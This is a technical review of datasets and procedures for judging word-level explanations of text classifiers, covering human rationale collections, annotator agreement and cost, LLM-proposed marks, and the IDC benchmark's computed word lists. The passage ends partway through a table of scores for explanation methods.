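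### What the existing collections contain

The oldest widely used marks are on film reviews. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected them to train better classifiers. One of the three marked 1,800 reviews, with an average of 8.55 phrases in each. Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark the most important words and phrases that indicated whether someone should see the film, but they did not have to mark everything and could skim plot summaries.

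That is sensible for training a classifier but a problem for judging explanations, because an explanation loses precision when it includes good evidence that the annotator skipped. DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired two people to mark all the evidence in the 200 test reviews for their ERASER benchmark. The original marks cover 7 to 9 per cent of a review and the exhaustive ones about 19 per cent, so an explanation that included all the evidence would have a precision of at most about half against the original marks. Most of the other six datasets in ERASER have marks on whole sentences or longer passages, which are of little use for judging individual words.

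One exception is e-SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to highlight the words essential to the label and then write an explanation using at least half of them. One worker annotated each training pair, and three annotated each validation and test pair.

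The annotation website also required at least one highlighted word in each sentence of a contradiction, and allowed highlights only in the second sentence of a neutral pair. If a classifier's label for a neutral pair depended on a word in the first sentence, an explanation that correctly reported this would lose precision. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) criticizes the highlights more generally, calling them a side product of collecting written explanations and not accepting them as explanations in their own right.

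Wang and colleagues designed their marks for evaluation from the start. Language students marked every word that supported the label, then sorted the words into sets. Each set had to justify the label by itself and contain no unnecessary words. One sentence praising a film's "fresh dialogue, energetic music, and good-natured spunk" has three such sets. Senior annotators scored the results, sent weak ones back for correction and discarded any text that still failed after three rounds. This probably gives cleaner marks, but it also removes the texts that people find hardest to mark.

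| Collection | Texts | Unit marked | Reported check on the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaidan and colleagues | 1,800 film reviews | Phrase | 40 to 80% of one annotator's marks overlapped another's |
| ERASER, exhaustive film reviews | 200 | Phrase | Kappa 0.71 with the merged marks |
| e-SNLI | About 570,000 sentence pairs | Word | Kappa 0.74 with the majority of three |
| Wang and colleagues, English sentiment | 1,999 originals paired with edited copies | Word, grouped in sets | Scores from senior annotators |

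The overlap figures for Zaidan and colleagues come from a separate study of four annotators, in which two phrases counted as overlapping if they shared at least one word.

DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with merged marks that included that annotator's own choices, so the two kappas may overstate how well the annotators agreed with each other. In the earlier example, two markers each chose 20 words out of 100, and their kappa with each other was 0.375. If the merged marks are the 10 words both chose, each marker agrees with them on 90 of the 100 words, and kappa rises to 0.62. Something similar probably happened with the film reviews. Those had only two annotators, whose average recall against the merged marks was 0.99, which suggests that the merged marks were the words both had chosen.

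### Were large word-level sets lacking?

The 2022 IDC paper justified its computed labels by saying that no large public dataset had marks on individual words. It described ERASER and e-SNLI as marking only clauses or phrases. This is mostly true of ERASER but not of e-SNLI, where workers highlighted single words and an unbroken highlight averages fewer than two words. Wang and colleagues list e-SNLI, HateXplain and Hummingbird as earlier datasets with word-level marks.

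The claim is better supported when limited to documents of ordinary length with a sentiment or topic label. This excludes e-SNLI, whose texts average 16 words, compared with 774 for the film reviews in ERASER, and whose task is to judge how two sentences relate. For such documents, the available marks were on phrases or covered few texts. Researchers sometimes collected their own marks. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) had experts highlight words in newsgroup posts about medicine and electronics. *SIDU-TXT* (2024) still compared explanations with marks on only 50 film reviews.

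Treating each word in a marked phrase as a marked word distorts the scores. One of the examples in Zaidan and colleagues' guidelines is "the romance was enchanting". An explanation that selects only "enchanting" would have a recall of 1/4 on this phrase, while one that selects "the" and "was" would have 1/2. The original marks in the film reviews average nearly eight words, so the problem affects most of them.

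### What marking costs

Zaidan and colleagues measured how much longer annotators take when they mark reasons as well as choose a label. Two paid students (A1 and A2) and two of the researchers (AX and AY) did each task on 50 reviews. The times are in minutes per kilobyte of text, and a review is about four kilobytes.

| Annotator | Label only | Reasons only, label given | Label and reasons | Label and reasons ÷ label only |
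|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.252 | 0.396 | 0.399 | 1.6 |
| A2 | 0.112 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 4.5 |
| AX | 0.150 | 0.242 | 0.288 | 1.9 |
| AY | 0.422 | 0.626 | 1.010 | 2.4 |

Marking reasons roughly doubled the time for three of the four annotators. Doing both tasks together was also faster than doing them separately, because an annotator has to find some reasons anyway to choose a label. A2 was the exception, mainly because A2 labelled reviews so quickly. Fast readers may be able to judge a review without noting which words decided it.

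These times are for marking a few convincing phrases per review, and marking all the evidence takes longer. DeYoung and colleagues hired two annotators for film reviews, who took an average of five minutes per review at $8.50 an hour, so each review cost about 70 cents. Crowd workers took 21 minutes per Wikipedia article in the BoolQ dataset and received $1.50, a low rate that the researchers had not intended. Medical professionals took 31 minutes to mark a report of a clinical trial, which cost $13.

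At the film-review rate, having two people mark 10,000 reviews would take about 1,700 hours and cost about $14,000 in wages. That is a lot for a small research group, but it hardly explains on its own why no such dataset existed. The cost would be much higher in specialised fields. Schmidt and Biessmann also note that comparing explanations with human intuitions is hard to scale because each task needs its own study. The IDC paper says that marking words takes much longer than labelling documents, but bases this on its researchers' experience and gives no timings. It gives disagreement between annotators as a second obstacle and reports a measurement of it.

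### Two annotators and 250 product reviews

The IDC researchers drew 125 positive and 125 negative reviews at random from a collection of Amazon product reviews. Positive reviews had four or five stars and negative ones had one or two. The researchers left out three-star reviews. Two university-educated native English speakers labelled each review and marked the words that mattered. Written guidelines told them to ignore articles, focus on active verbs and consider each word independently.

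The kappa between the two people who marked words was 0.39. They agreed on some key words, but each also marked several that the other had not. If each marked about a fifth of the words, roughly half of the words one person marked were also marked by the other.

This is a small study, and a different pair of annotators might have produced a noticeably different figure. The guidelines may also have caused some of the disagreement. For example, neither word in "never leaks" is praise by itself, so an annotator who considers each word independently might mark neither, while one who reads the whole phrase would mark both. The instruction to focus on verbs also fits poorly with reviews, where much of the praise is in adjectives such as "fantastic" and "magical", which the IDC paper uses as examples of important words.

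Still, 0.39 is roughly in line with other comparisons between annotators. For HateXplain, a set of online posts each marked by three people, *Learning to Explain* (2026) cites an agreement of 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The IDC researchers suggest that people would agree more on phrases than on words. The overlap figures for film reviews don't show whether this is true, because they count two phrases that share a single word as agreement.

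### Why careful people mark different words

Two annotators might mark different words in this invented 20-word review: "This blender is fantastic. It never leaks and is very easy to clean. I love it and use it daily." One might mark the clearest words of praise, and the other might mark everything that would persuade a buyer.

| | Words marked | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | fantastic, easy, love | 3 |
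| Annotator 2 | fantastic, never leaks, very easy to clean, love | 8 |

Both choices are defensible, and the two annotators understand the review in the same way. They agree on the three words they both marked and the 12 that neither did, yet kappa is only 0.42. The first annotator has a recall of 3/8 when the second's marks are the standard, and the second has a precision of 3/8 when the first's are.

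"Never leaks" is a redundant cue, since the review is clearly positive without it. Annotators often leave out such cues. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) gives the example of a comment with two personal attacks, only one of which was marked. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, expect people to mark most of the evidence when there is little of it, but only the strongest evidence when there is a lot. Long documents should therefore produce more disagreement than short ones, and the IDC researchers report the same from experience.

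Zaidan and Eisner found that annotators tend to mark full phrases and to stop at punctuation or the end of a major phrase. Some annotators prefer one long mark to several short ones, so they also mark unimportant words that lie between important ones.

Function words such as "to" and "very" are a problem because only some of them matter. In e-SNLI, where annotators highlighted 18 per cent of the words, *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) found that a large share of the highlighted words were verbs, nouns and adjectives. But "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and "very" strengthens it. In film reviews, Zaidan and Eisner noticed that "no", "not", "so", "very" and "quite" began a mark at more than twice the average rate. Annotators who are told to ignore articles must still decide whether to mark all of these words.

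People also differ in how much evidence they think is worth marking. Among the four annotators in the timing study, A1 marked about 5 phrases per review and AY marked more than 11. AY's marks overlapped 80 per cent of A1's, while A1's overlapped only 40 per cent of AY's, so much of the difference was in thoroughness.

Annotators' marking habits are stable enough to predict. Zaidan and Eisner used 100 reviews to train a statistical model of marking style for each of four annotators. A model trained on a person's own marks predicted that person's marks on other reviews at least as well as a model trained on anyone else's. Every model also predicted the other annotators' marks better than a simple model that ignored the text, so their marking styles had a good deal in common.

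Instructions can also change what people mark. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, recruited crowd workers with different qualifications and gave good workers different instructions for the same task. The quality of the marks depended heavily on the workers' qualifications, and the instructions could steer workers towards particular marks. They add that published datasets often omit these details, which makes it hard to know why two datasets differ.

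### When to merge the marks

Evaluators usually want one standard per document, so they merge the annotators' marks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses both the union (every word that anyone marked) and the intersection (only the words that everyone marked). In the blender review, the union is the second annotator's eight words and the intersection is the first annotator's three. An explanation that selects "fantastic", "never" and "leaks" has a precision of 1 against the union and 1/3 against the intersection.

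Merging annotators' marks helps when they differ because of slips or uneven effort. With three or more annotators, a majority vote removes one person's slips. A union recovers redundant cues that some annotators skipped, so it suits an evaluator who wants to credit an explanation for every good reason it finds. An intersection keeps only the words everyone marked, so it is safer for checking whether an explanation finds the most obvious reasons.

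Merging people's marks hides real disagreement when they interpret the text differently. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues, AX marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive. AY called the same review negative and marked part of the same passage as a reason. The union of their marks would combine evidence for opposite conclusions, and the intersection would present a disputed passage as the one point of agreement. Zaidan and colleagues left reviews with conflicting labels out of their pairwise agreement figures, which is better than merging the marks but hides how often such conflicts occur.

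One way to avoid merging is to put each reason in its own set, as Wang and colleagues do, and check whether an explanation contains at least one complete reason. In the blender review, "never leaks" could be one set and "very easy to clean" another. An evaluator can also score an explanation against each annotator separately and compare the result with the agreement between the annotators. If two people reach a kappa of 0.39 with each other, an explanation that reaches 0.35 with each of them agrees with them nearly as well as they agree with each other.

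### Marks made by language models

Language models can now propose which words to mark, so people only have to check them. *Learning to Explain* and *LIME-LLM* (2026) both judge explanation methods against marks made this way. Both use English sentences from SST-2, which are labeled for sentiment, and CoLA, which are labeled as grammatical or not. Two people independently checked a sample of the proposed marks. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.84 on 195 sentences from SST-2 and 0.64 on 51 from CoLA.

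*Learning to Explain* presents these values as comparable to or higher than those of earlier human-marked datasets, including the 0.46 for HateXplain. The comparison is misleading because the HateXplain annotators each chose words for themselves, while the two checkers started from the same proposal. Someone who sees "excellent" already highlighted will probably accept it, and may not notice a second reason that the model left out. The alpha therefore shows that the checkers responded alike, but it doesn't measure how closely the model's marks match those that people would make from scratch. The SST-2 marks also average only three words, typically obvious ones such as "excellent" or "terrible", so high agreement on them is weak evidence that people would agree on long reviews.

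Marks made this way probably cost much less than human marks, since people check only a sample. It is hard to say how much less, because the token counts and running times in *LIME-LLM* cover its method of producing explanations, not the marking.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the document labels given by 13 language models with those given by human annotators. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' average agreement with one annotator was about 0.89 when two other annotators agreed with each other and 0.66 when they did not. Much of the disagreement between models and people is therefore on texts that also divide people. If the same is true of marked words, a model's marks would be more useful for texts where the reasons for a label are obvious than for those where a standard is hardest to obtain.

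People and models can agree on a label for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a study of ethical judgments, describes a case in which people and models all rejected an excuse about paying at a toll booth. Most people said that the excuse was irrelevant to the duty, whereas the models called the case morally wrong, apparently because the car was stolen. This bias varies between models. Claude was an exception to the general pattern, with high agreement on labels and reasons close to those people gave. The study used categories of reasons, not marked words, but a model with the same bias could highlight "stolen" where people would highlight the excuse. Checkers who see only the model's proposal might well accept "stolen" as reasonable. It is more reliable to have people mark a sample of texts without seeing the model's choices, then compare the two sets of marks.

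## Building pseudo ground truth from labelled documents

People have labelled far more documents than words. *ferret* (2022), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, offers 2,000 film reviews with marked phrases, while *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation* (Chen and Ji, 2019) uses 50,000 film reviews labelled only as positive or negative. Online shops gain more labelled text every day as customers post reviews with star ratings. Pseudo ground truth consists of words that a program marks as important using such document labels. If "fantastic" appears in thousands of positive reviews and hardly any negative ones, the program can mark it as a reason for the positive label without anyone reading the reviews.

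Once the program exists, marking a million reviews takes no more human work than marking a thousand. To move to a new subject or language, a developer needs only labelled documents from it. The program applies one rule throughout, so the marks don't depend on how thorough an annotator is, and it marks single words instead of phrases. Its marks are also based on the vocabulary of thousands of writers, whereas human marks usually reflect the habits of two or three annotators.

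Computed word lists can also be better than lists that experts write. In *Sentiment Analysis in Finance* (2023), a list drawn from the explanations of neural classifiers labelled financial sentences with 0.837 accuracy, compared with 0.303 for an established hand-made list. The hand-made list left many sentences unlabelled because it contained too few words. Labelling a sentence correctly is easier than marking the right words in it, so this result is stronger evidence for the coverage of computed lists than for their precision.

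Khaleel, Qi and colleagues (2022) built the benchmark in *IDC* on this approach. It uses three procedures, each of which turns labelled documents into one list of important words per class. In a positive review, the marked words are those that appear on the positive list.

### Weighted gram activation

Weighted gram activation (WGA) trains a classifier and records which words contribute most to its class scores. The classifier is a small convolutional network with one layer of filters, 50 each for windows of three, four and five words. WGA runs the classifier on the training documents and keeps only those the classifier labels correctly.

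For each of these documents, let $F[j,k]$ be the response of filter $k$ to the window at position $j$. One backward pass gives the gradient of the class score with respect to every response. WGA takes the largest gradient at each position, $\delta[j]$, and scores the window there:

$$z[j]=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \delta[j]\,F[j,k]\Big)$$

This resembles Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM gives each filter its own weight. WGA's formula applies the largest gradient at a position to every filter there, including filters that lower the class score. Suppose two filters have gradients of 0.8 and −0.5 and responses of 0.2 and 1.0. Multiplying each response by its own gradient gives 0.16 − 0.50 = −0.34, so the window counts against the class. WGA's formula gives 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the same window counts strongly for the class. Khaleel and colleagues don't explain why they apply the largest gradient to every filter.

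The next step divides the window's score among its words. For a word $w$ with embedding $e(w)$ and a filter $f$, the share is

$$s_w(f)=\frac{e(w)\cdot f[w]}{\text{response of } f \text{ to the whole window}}\times z[j]$$

where $f[w]$ is the part of the filter that lines up with $w$. Suppose a filter responds to "and very sturdy" with 2.0, of which 0.1 comes from "and", 0.5 from "very" and 1.4 from "sturdy". If the window's score is 0.6, the words receive 0.03, 0.15 and 0.42. LRP divides relevance by the same kind of proportional rule, which invites the suspicion that WGA's labels favour LRP.

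These shares give one map of word scores for each window size, and WGA averages the three maps. It then averages each word's scores over the documents of a class to get $RS[w,c]$, the relevance of word $w$ to class $c$. Khaleel and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, although the two formulas alone don't guarantee that. A word joins the list for class $c$ if it passes two tests:

$$RS[w,c]\ge 0.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad RS[w,c]-RS[w,c']\ge 0.25 \ \text{ for every other class } c'$$

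With invented scores, the rule works like this:

| Word | Positive | Negative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| magical | 0.55 | 0.20 | Positive list, with a margin of 0.35 |
| plot | 0.40 | 0.30 | No list, because the margin is only 0.10 |
| sturdy | 0.28 | 0.01 | No list, because 0.28 is below 0.3 |

The margin keeps out words that matter to both classes. Khaleel and colleagues used the same two thresholds for every dataset.

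The averaging may let rare words onto the lists. It presumably covers only documents that contain the word, since otherwise a word would have to appear in at least 30 per cent of a class's documents to reach 0.3. If so, an actor's name that occurs in only one enthusiastic review could join the positive list on the basis of a single high score. Khaleel and colleagues mention no minimum number of occurrences.

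WGA's lists also reflect whatever the classifier learned. A network trained for WGA on the newsgroup posts that Ribeiro and colleagues used would probably learn to rely on "Posting", as their classifier did, and the pseudo ground truth would then include the word as a correct answer.

### An integer program

The second procedure needs no classifier. It chooses words by solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The procedure starts with a vocabulary of the words with the highest TF-IDF, a weight that rises with a word's frequency in a document and falls with the number of documents that contain it.

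For each class $c$, let $v^c$ be a row of zeros and ones with one entry per vocabulary word, where a 1 puts the word on the list for $c$. A document $d$ is a similar row, where a 1 means that it contains the word. The product $d\cdot v^c$ then counts how many words from the list for $c$ occur in $d$. With $D^c$ as the documents of class $c$, the program is

$$\min_{v}\ \sum_{c}\ \sum_{d\in D^c}\ \sum_{\hat c\ne c} d\cdot v^{\hat c}$$

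subject to

$$\sum_{c} v^c[j]\le 1 \ \text{ for every word } j, \qquad d\cdot v^c\ge 1 \ \text{ for every class } c \text{ and every } d\in D^c$$

The objective counts how often words from one class's list appear in documents of another class. One constraint puts each word on at most one list, and the other requires every document to contain at least one word from its own class's list.

Putting a word on the positive list adds a one-point penalty to the objective for every negative document that contains it, and putting it on the negative list adds one for every positive document that contains it. A small example has two positive reviews, "great plot" and "great cast dull end", and two negative ones, "dull plot" and "dull cast".

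| Word | Cost on the positive list | Cost on the negative list |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 2 |
| end | 0 | 1 |
| plot | 1 | 1 |
| cast | 1 | 1 |
| dull | 2 | 1 |

"Great" covers both positive reviews at no cost. Putting any word on the negative list costs at least 1, and "dull" is the only word that covers both negative reviews by itself. The solution is therefore "great" for positive and "dull" for negative, with a total cost of 1. A reader would choose the same words, even though "dull" also appears in a positive review.

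### The missing preference for short lists

Khaleel and colleagues want the smallest possible list for each class, but their printed objective doesn't enforce this. "End" appears in no negative review, so adding it to the positive list incurs no penalty. The lists "great" and "great, end" are therefore equally good solutions, and the solver may return either.

The program is adapted from one in *Continual Rare-Class Recognition with Emerging Novel Subclasses* (Nguyen, Wang and Akoglu, 2019), which was used to find words that characterise documents about corporate risks, such as "password" and "malware" for cyber attacks. Unlike the adapted program, the original minimises the number of chosen words plus the number of matches in the wrong documents. In the toy case, "great" and "dull" would score 2 + 1 = 3 and adding "end" would raise the total to 4, so it would select the shorter list.

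On real data, the omission could also cause rare, irrelevant words to replace informative ones. Suppose three positive reviews all contain "great", and each also contains a word that appears nowhere else in the collection: "popcorn", "Tuesday" and "Norway". If one negative review also contains "great", putting "great" on the positive list adds a penalty of 1, while the three rare words cover the same reviews with no penalty. The printed program therefore selects the rare words. Adding 1 for each selected word would reverse the choice, because the penalty would be 2 for "great" and 3 for the rare words. Most words in any collection are rare, so words with no penalty are common. Unless the released code adds the missing term, this may be one reason why MILP's marks agreed so little with those of the two annotators.

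Nguyen and colleagues also thought it too strict to require that every document contain a listed word. They let the program leave a document uncovered for a penalty of one point, and on their data it left 3.3 per cent of the risk documents uncovered. The IDC version has no such exception. Suppose the toy case had one more negative review, consisting only of the word "great", perhaps because the customer clicked the wrong star. "Great" would have to go on the negative list, so one odd review would reverse the label of the most informative word. The positive reviews would then need "plot" and "end", and the negative list would be "great" and "dull", giving an objective value of 4. If a positive review also consisted only of "great", the program would have no solution.

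### Scale and the Hybrid procedure

With two classes, each word can go on the positive list, the negative list or neither, so a vocabulary of 2,000 words allows $3^{2000}$ combinations, or about $10^{954}$. Solvers rule out most of these without checking them, but the work can still grow very fast. Khaleel and colleagues could not feasibly find an optimal solution on a very large dataset. For the Amazon product reviews, they used a random sample of 5,000 reviews and a vocabulary of 2,000 words.

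For a collection of 10,662 film reviews, they raised the vocabulary to 3,000 words but discarded documents with fewer than five words so that the solver could reach an optimum. This left about 2,000 documents for MILP. The reviews are sentences averaging 20 words, so very few can have fewer than five words in total, and the rule presumably counts only words in the vocabulary. If so, TF-IDF selected words that most reviews hardly use.

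The third procedure, Hybrid, uses the same integer program but takes its vocabulary from the words with the highest WGA relevance scores. TF-IDF ignores class labels, so it can give a high weight to the name of a character or product, whereas a high relevance score means that the word helped a classifier identify its class. About 7,000 film reviews met the five-word rule with this vocabulary. That figure is hard to reconcile with the reported split, which assigns 60 per cent of the collection, or about 6,400 reviews, to training.

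Hybrid improves the candidate words, but the program doesn't use their relevance scores when selecting from the fixed vocabulary. A word that barely made the vocabulary therefore counts the same as "fantastic". Hybrid also depends on a classifier, which MILP was meant to avoid, and has the same limits on scale as MILP.

Khaleel and colleagues blame those limits on the lack of parallel solvers and expect MILP and Hybrid to improve greatly with more data. More data would make the word counts more reliable, but it would also add more odd reviews like the one-word "great", all of which the program has to cover. Allowing some uncovered documents, as Nguyen and colleagues did, seems at least as important as a faster solver.

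WGA needs one forward and one backward pass per document, so the computation grows in proportion to the size of the collection. Of the three procedures, it comes closest to producing labels at any scale.

### One list per word

All three procedures put each word on at most one list, regardless of context. For example, the positive list might contain "great", "easy" and "love", and the negative list might contain "dull", "bad" and "leaks".

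| Review | Label | Words the lists mark | Words a reader might mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great cast, but the script is dull. | Negative | dull | dull |
| It never leaks and is not bad for the price. | Positive | None | never leaks, not bad |
| Not great, and not easy to clean. | Negative | None | not great, not easy |
| The acting isn't great, but the songs stayed with me for days. | Positive | great | stayed with me for days |

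The lists handle the first review well because each word keeps its usual meaning. In the second and third reviews, negation reverses the meaning of the listed words, so they are on the wrong class's list. No word counts as important, so an explanation that marks "never leaks" has a precision of zero and an undefined recall. The lists do worse on the last review, where the only word they count as important comes from the clause that is evidence against the label. An explanation that marks "great" gets a perfect score, and one that marks "songs stayed" gets no credit.

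When a word is often negated, WGA can only drop it. If many negative reviews contained "not great" and the classifier gave "great" a high relevance there, "great" would fail the margin of 0.25 and join neither list. The pseudo ground truth would then also miss "great" in "a great film". Topic labels have a similar problem. In posts about Christianity and atheism, "God" could be a good reason for either label, depending on the rest of the sentence, but WGA can put it on only one list.

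The errors in the lists are systematic, so they bias comparisons between explanation methods. A method that gives "great" a high score wherever it appears will match a fixed list better than one that correctly lowers the score after "not". Scoring against the lists therefore favours explanations that ignore context, and does so in the sentences where a developer most needs an explanation. Random errors would be less of a problem, because they would plausibly lower every method's score by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

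How much this matters depends on how often context changes the meaning of a listed word. One way to find out is to compare the neural model with a classifier that only counts words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) makes this comparison on 10,103 sentences from SST-2, and also tests whether the features inside a model only detect words from a sentiment lexicon. A fixed list probably loses little on a dataset where counting words works nearly as well as the neural model. If the neural model does much better, it must be using something the list leaves out.

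A word list also cannot be used to judge explanations that score combinations of words. *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* (Ballestero Ribó, 2025) studies a method that assigns importance to both single words and their interactions. Such a method could show that "not" and "great" each contribute little but together lower the classifier's score sharply. An evaluator would have to split the pair back into single words to compare this result with an IDC list.

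### Ready-made word lists

Researchers can also use an existing word list as the standard. Chen and Ji used SentiWordNet, which gives each word a positive, a negative and a neutral score. "Truly" scores 0.625 positive, 0 negative and 0.375 neutral. Their test adds up the scores of the keywords in an explanation and checks whether the total has the same sign as the classifier's label. An explanation also passes if its keywords have no sentiment and the classifier's label is wrong.

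On 100 sentences from film reviews, LIME's explanations of a convolutional network passed this test 56 per cent of the time. When people judged the sentiment of the same keywords, the explanations passed 85 per cent of the time. Chen and Ji suspect that the list is missing too many words. One of their examples suggests that it also lacks some meanings of words. For a review that begins "a truly moving experience", they give the keywords "a", "moving" and "can" a positive score of zero, although "moving" is praise here.

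Scores based on the list still matched human judgments about which of two classifiers had better explanations, in both collections where Chen and Ji made the comparison. They had trained the better one with extra examples made by deleting SentiWordNet words, so its higher score on a SentiWordNet test is unsurprising. But the human judges didn't use the list, and they also gave that classifier higher scores. A crude list may therefore be good enough to detect a difference between classifiers even when many of its scores for individual explanations are wrong.

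*ToxiSpanSE* (2023) measures more directly how well a word list reproduces human marks. On programmers' code review comments, a list of toxic words reached an F1 score of 0.69 against the words people had marked as toxic, while a RoBERTa model trained on human marks reached 0.88. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect match. The list produced false positives because some of its words aren't always toxic, which is the context problem again. Toxic comments are also a favourable case for a word list, since insults and swear words are easier to list than reasons for liking a product.

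A word list stops being an independent standard once developers train on it. *LEXPLAIN* (Ahia, Gonen and colleagues, 2023) uses sentiment and toxicity lexicons to guide a classifier's explanations during training. The researchers report better explanations with no loss of accuracy, but a high score against the same lexicons would mainly show that the training had worked.

Word lists can also come from the two kinds of evidence that IDC uses. *Lexicools at SemEval-2023 Task 10* describes lists of sexist words built from word counts, as in MILP, and from a classifier's Shapley values, which play the role of relevance scores in WGA. The word counts go into a measure called pointwise mutual information:

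$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w,c)$ is the share of documents that belong to class $c$ and contain $w$. In the toy case, "great" and "end" both score $\log 2$ for the positive class, although "great" appears in two positive reviews and "end" in only one. Rare words are therefore a problem for this measure too, and the usual precaution is to require a minimum count.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) avoids part of the context problem because people rated the phrases in its sentences as well as the single words, so "not great" can have a different rating from "great". *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) uses these ratings as a standard and measures their correlation with importance scores. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* converts the phrase ratings into marks on words. Both approaches avoid new marking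 but need a collection in which people have already rated every phrase. SST is small compared with collections that have only document labels, with about 9,600 sentences.

None of these lists contains information about the classifier under test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, classes comparisons with reasons derived from such substitute labels as tests of plausibility, not faithfulness. WGA is a partial exception because its scores come from a classifier, but they are averages over a whole collection, so they can't show which words decided the label of one document.

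### A classifier that selects its own words

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Simons (2023) took pseudo ground truth from the classifier itself. This classifier, ExPred, checks claims against Wikipedia passages in two stages. The first stage selects words from the passage. The second replaces each unselected word with a full stop, then predicts whether the claim is true. Simons treated the selected words as the correct answer and compared them with the words that LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients scored highest.

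These labels have an advantage over IDC's lists because ExPred can select a word in one passage and leave it out in another. They also partly reflect how the classifier reaches its decision, since the second stage never sees the unselected words and so cannot have used them directly. However, it may still ignore many of the selected words. The labels also exist only for classifiers with this two-stage design.

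Simons measured the mismatch by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. Two sets of 10 words with 5 in common have a distance of 1 − 5/15, or about 0.67. On 100 test claims and 100 training claims, Integrated Gradients was closer to ExPred's selection than LIME and SHAP were when only the highest-scoring words counted, but none of the three was close at any cut-off.

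The comparison was unfair, however. LIME and SHAP started from the full passage, while Integrated Gradients started from the version in which ExPred had replaced the unselected words with full stops. A method that gave every full stop the lowest score would have recovered the selection. LIME and SHAP were also limited to 300 altered copies of each passage, which Simons thinks may have been too few for the longer ones. Even with that limit, a single claim took about half an hour.

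Simons also asked 19 people with technical backgrounds to judge the explanations. They gave Integrated Gradients higher ratings on average and most often ranked it first in three of five comparisons, but most often ranked it last in the other two. Their answers don't depend on ExPred's selection, but they come from too few people and passages to settle which method is best.

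## How the computed labels compared with people and what they said of six methods

Khaleel and colleagues compared their computed labels with the words two people had marked, then used the labels to score six explanation methods. They also deleted the listed words and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. The results separate good explanation methods from bad ones only coarsely, and the paper contains several errors that affect how to interpret these results.

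### Agreement with the two annotators

Khaleel and colleagues compared the computed labels with those of their two annotators on the 250 Amazon product reviews, where the annotators' agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.39. The table gives the kappa between each set of computed labels and each annotator.

| Labels | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.335 |
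| MILP | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.115 |

WGA agreed with Annotator 2 slightly more than Annotator 1 did, and Khaleel and colleagues conclude that WGA's labels deserve high confidence. This conclusion is too generous, because WGA's average is below 0.39 and a difference of 0.02 could easily be noise. If the reviews average 50 words, the marks cover 12,500 words, and sampling error alone would be about 0.01 even if every word were independent evidence. The real error is larger because a list gives a word the same label every time it recurs.

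The small number of annotators is a bigger problem than the number of reviews. WGA's agreement with the two annotators differs by 0.15, so a third could plausibly have agreed with it much more or much less. The difference may arise only because Annotator 2 marked about as many words as WGA did. Someone who marks 10 words in 100 can't reach a kappa above 0.62 with someone who marks 20, even if all 10 are among the 20. Khaleel and colleagues don't say how many words each person marked. They say that good labels should overlap with the words both people chose, but they report agreement only with each person separately.

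Kappa corrects for marks made at random, but not for agreement that a simple rule could produce. Suppose half the words in a 100-word review are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, and a person marks 20 of them. A program that marks all 50 agrees with the person on 20 marked words and 50 unmarked ones, so $p_o = 0.70$. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.40. That is about as high as WGA's better result, though the program uses no information about sentiment. The annotators' instructions to ignore articles would help such a rule. Khaleel and colleagues didn't compare WGA with a rule like this or with an existing sentiment list, so it is hard to say how much of the agreement comes from WGA's class scores.

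The large difference between WGA and the other two procedures is more reliable, at least for these two annotators. MILP and Hybrid may have done badly because they used only 5,000 reviews. Running WGA on the same sample would have tested this explanation, but Khaleel and colleagues do not report doing so.

Khaleel and colleagues say in their abstract that the labels agree with human annotators on film reviews, but the annotators marked product reviews. The comparison of explanation methods did use film reviews, and nobody checked the film lists against people. WGA might agree less well with people on films, because film critics praise and condemn in a wider vocabulary, while a list for product reviews can rely on words such as "sturdy" and "broke".

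### Scores for six explanation methods

To compare explanation methods, Khaleel and colleagues trained a convolutional network of the same design as WGA's using the 10,662 film-review sentences, with a fifth of them, about 2,130, kept for testing. They scored the words each method marked in the test sentences against the three sets of computed labels. Each cell gives kappa, precision and recall in that order.

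| Explanation method | WGA labels | MILP labels | Hybrid labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.17 / 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.27 / 0.41 / 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 / 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.25 / 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.43 / 0.57 / 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 / 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.25 / 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.56 / 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 / 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.43 / 0.58 / 0.51 |
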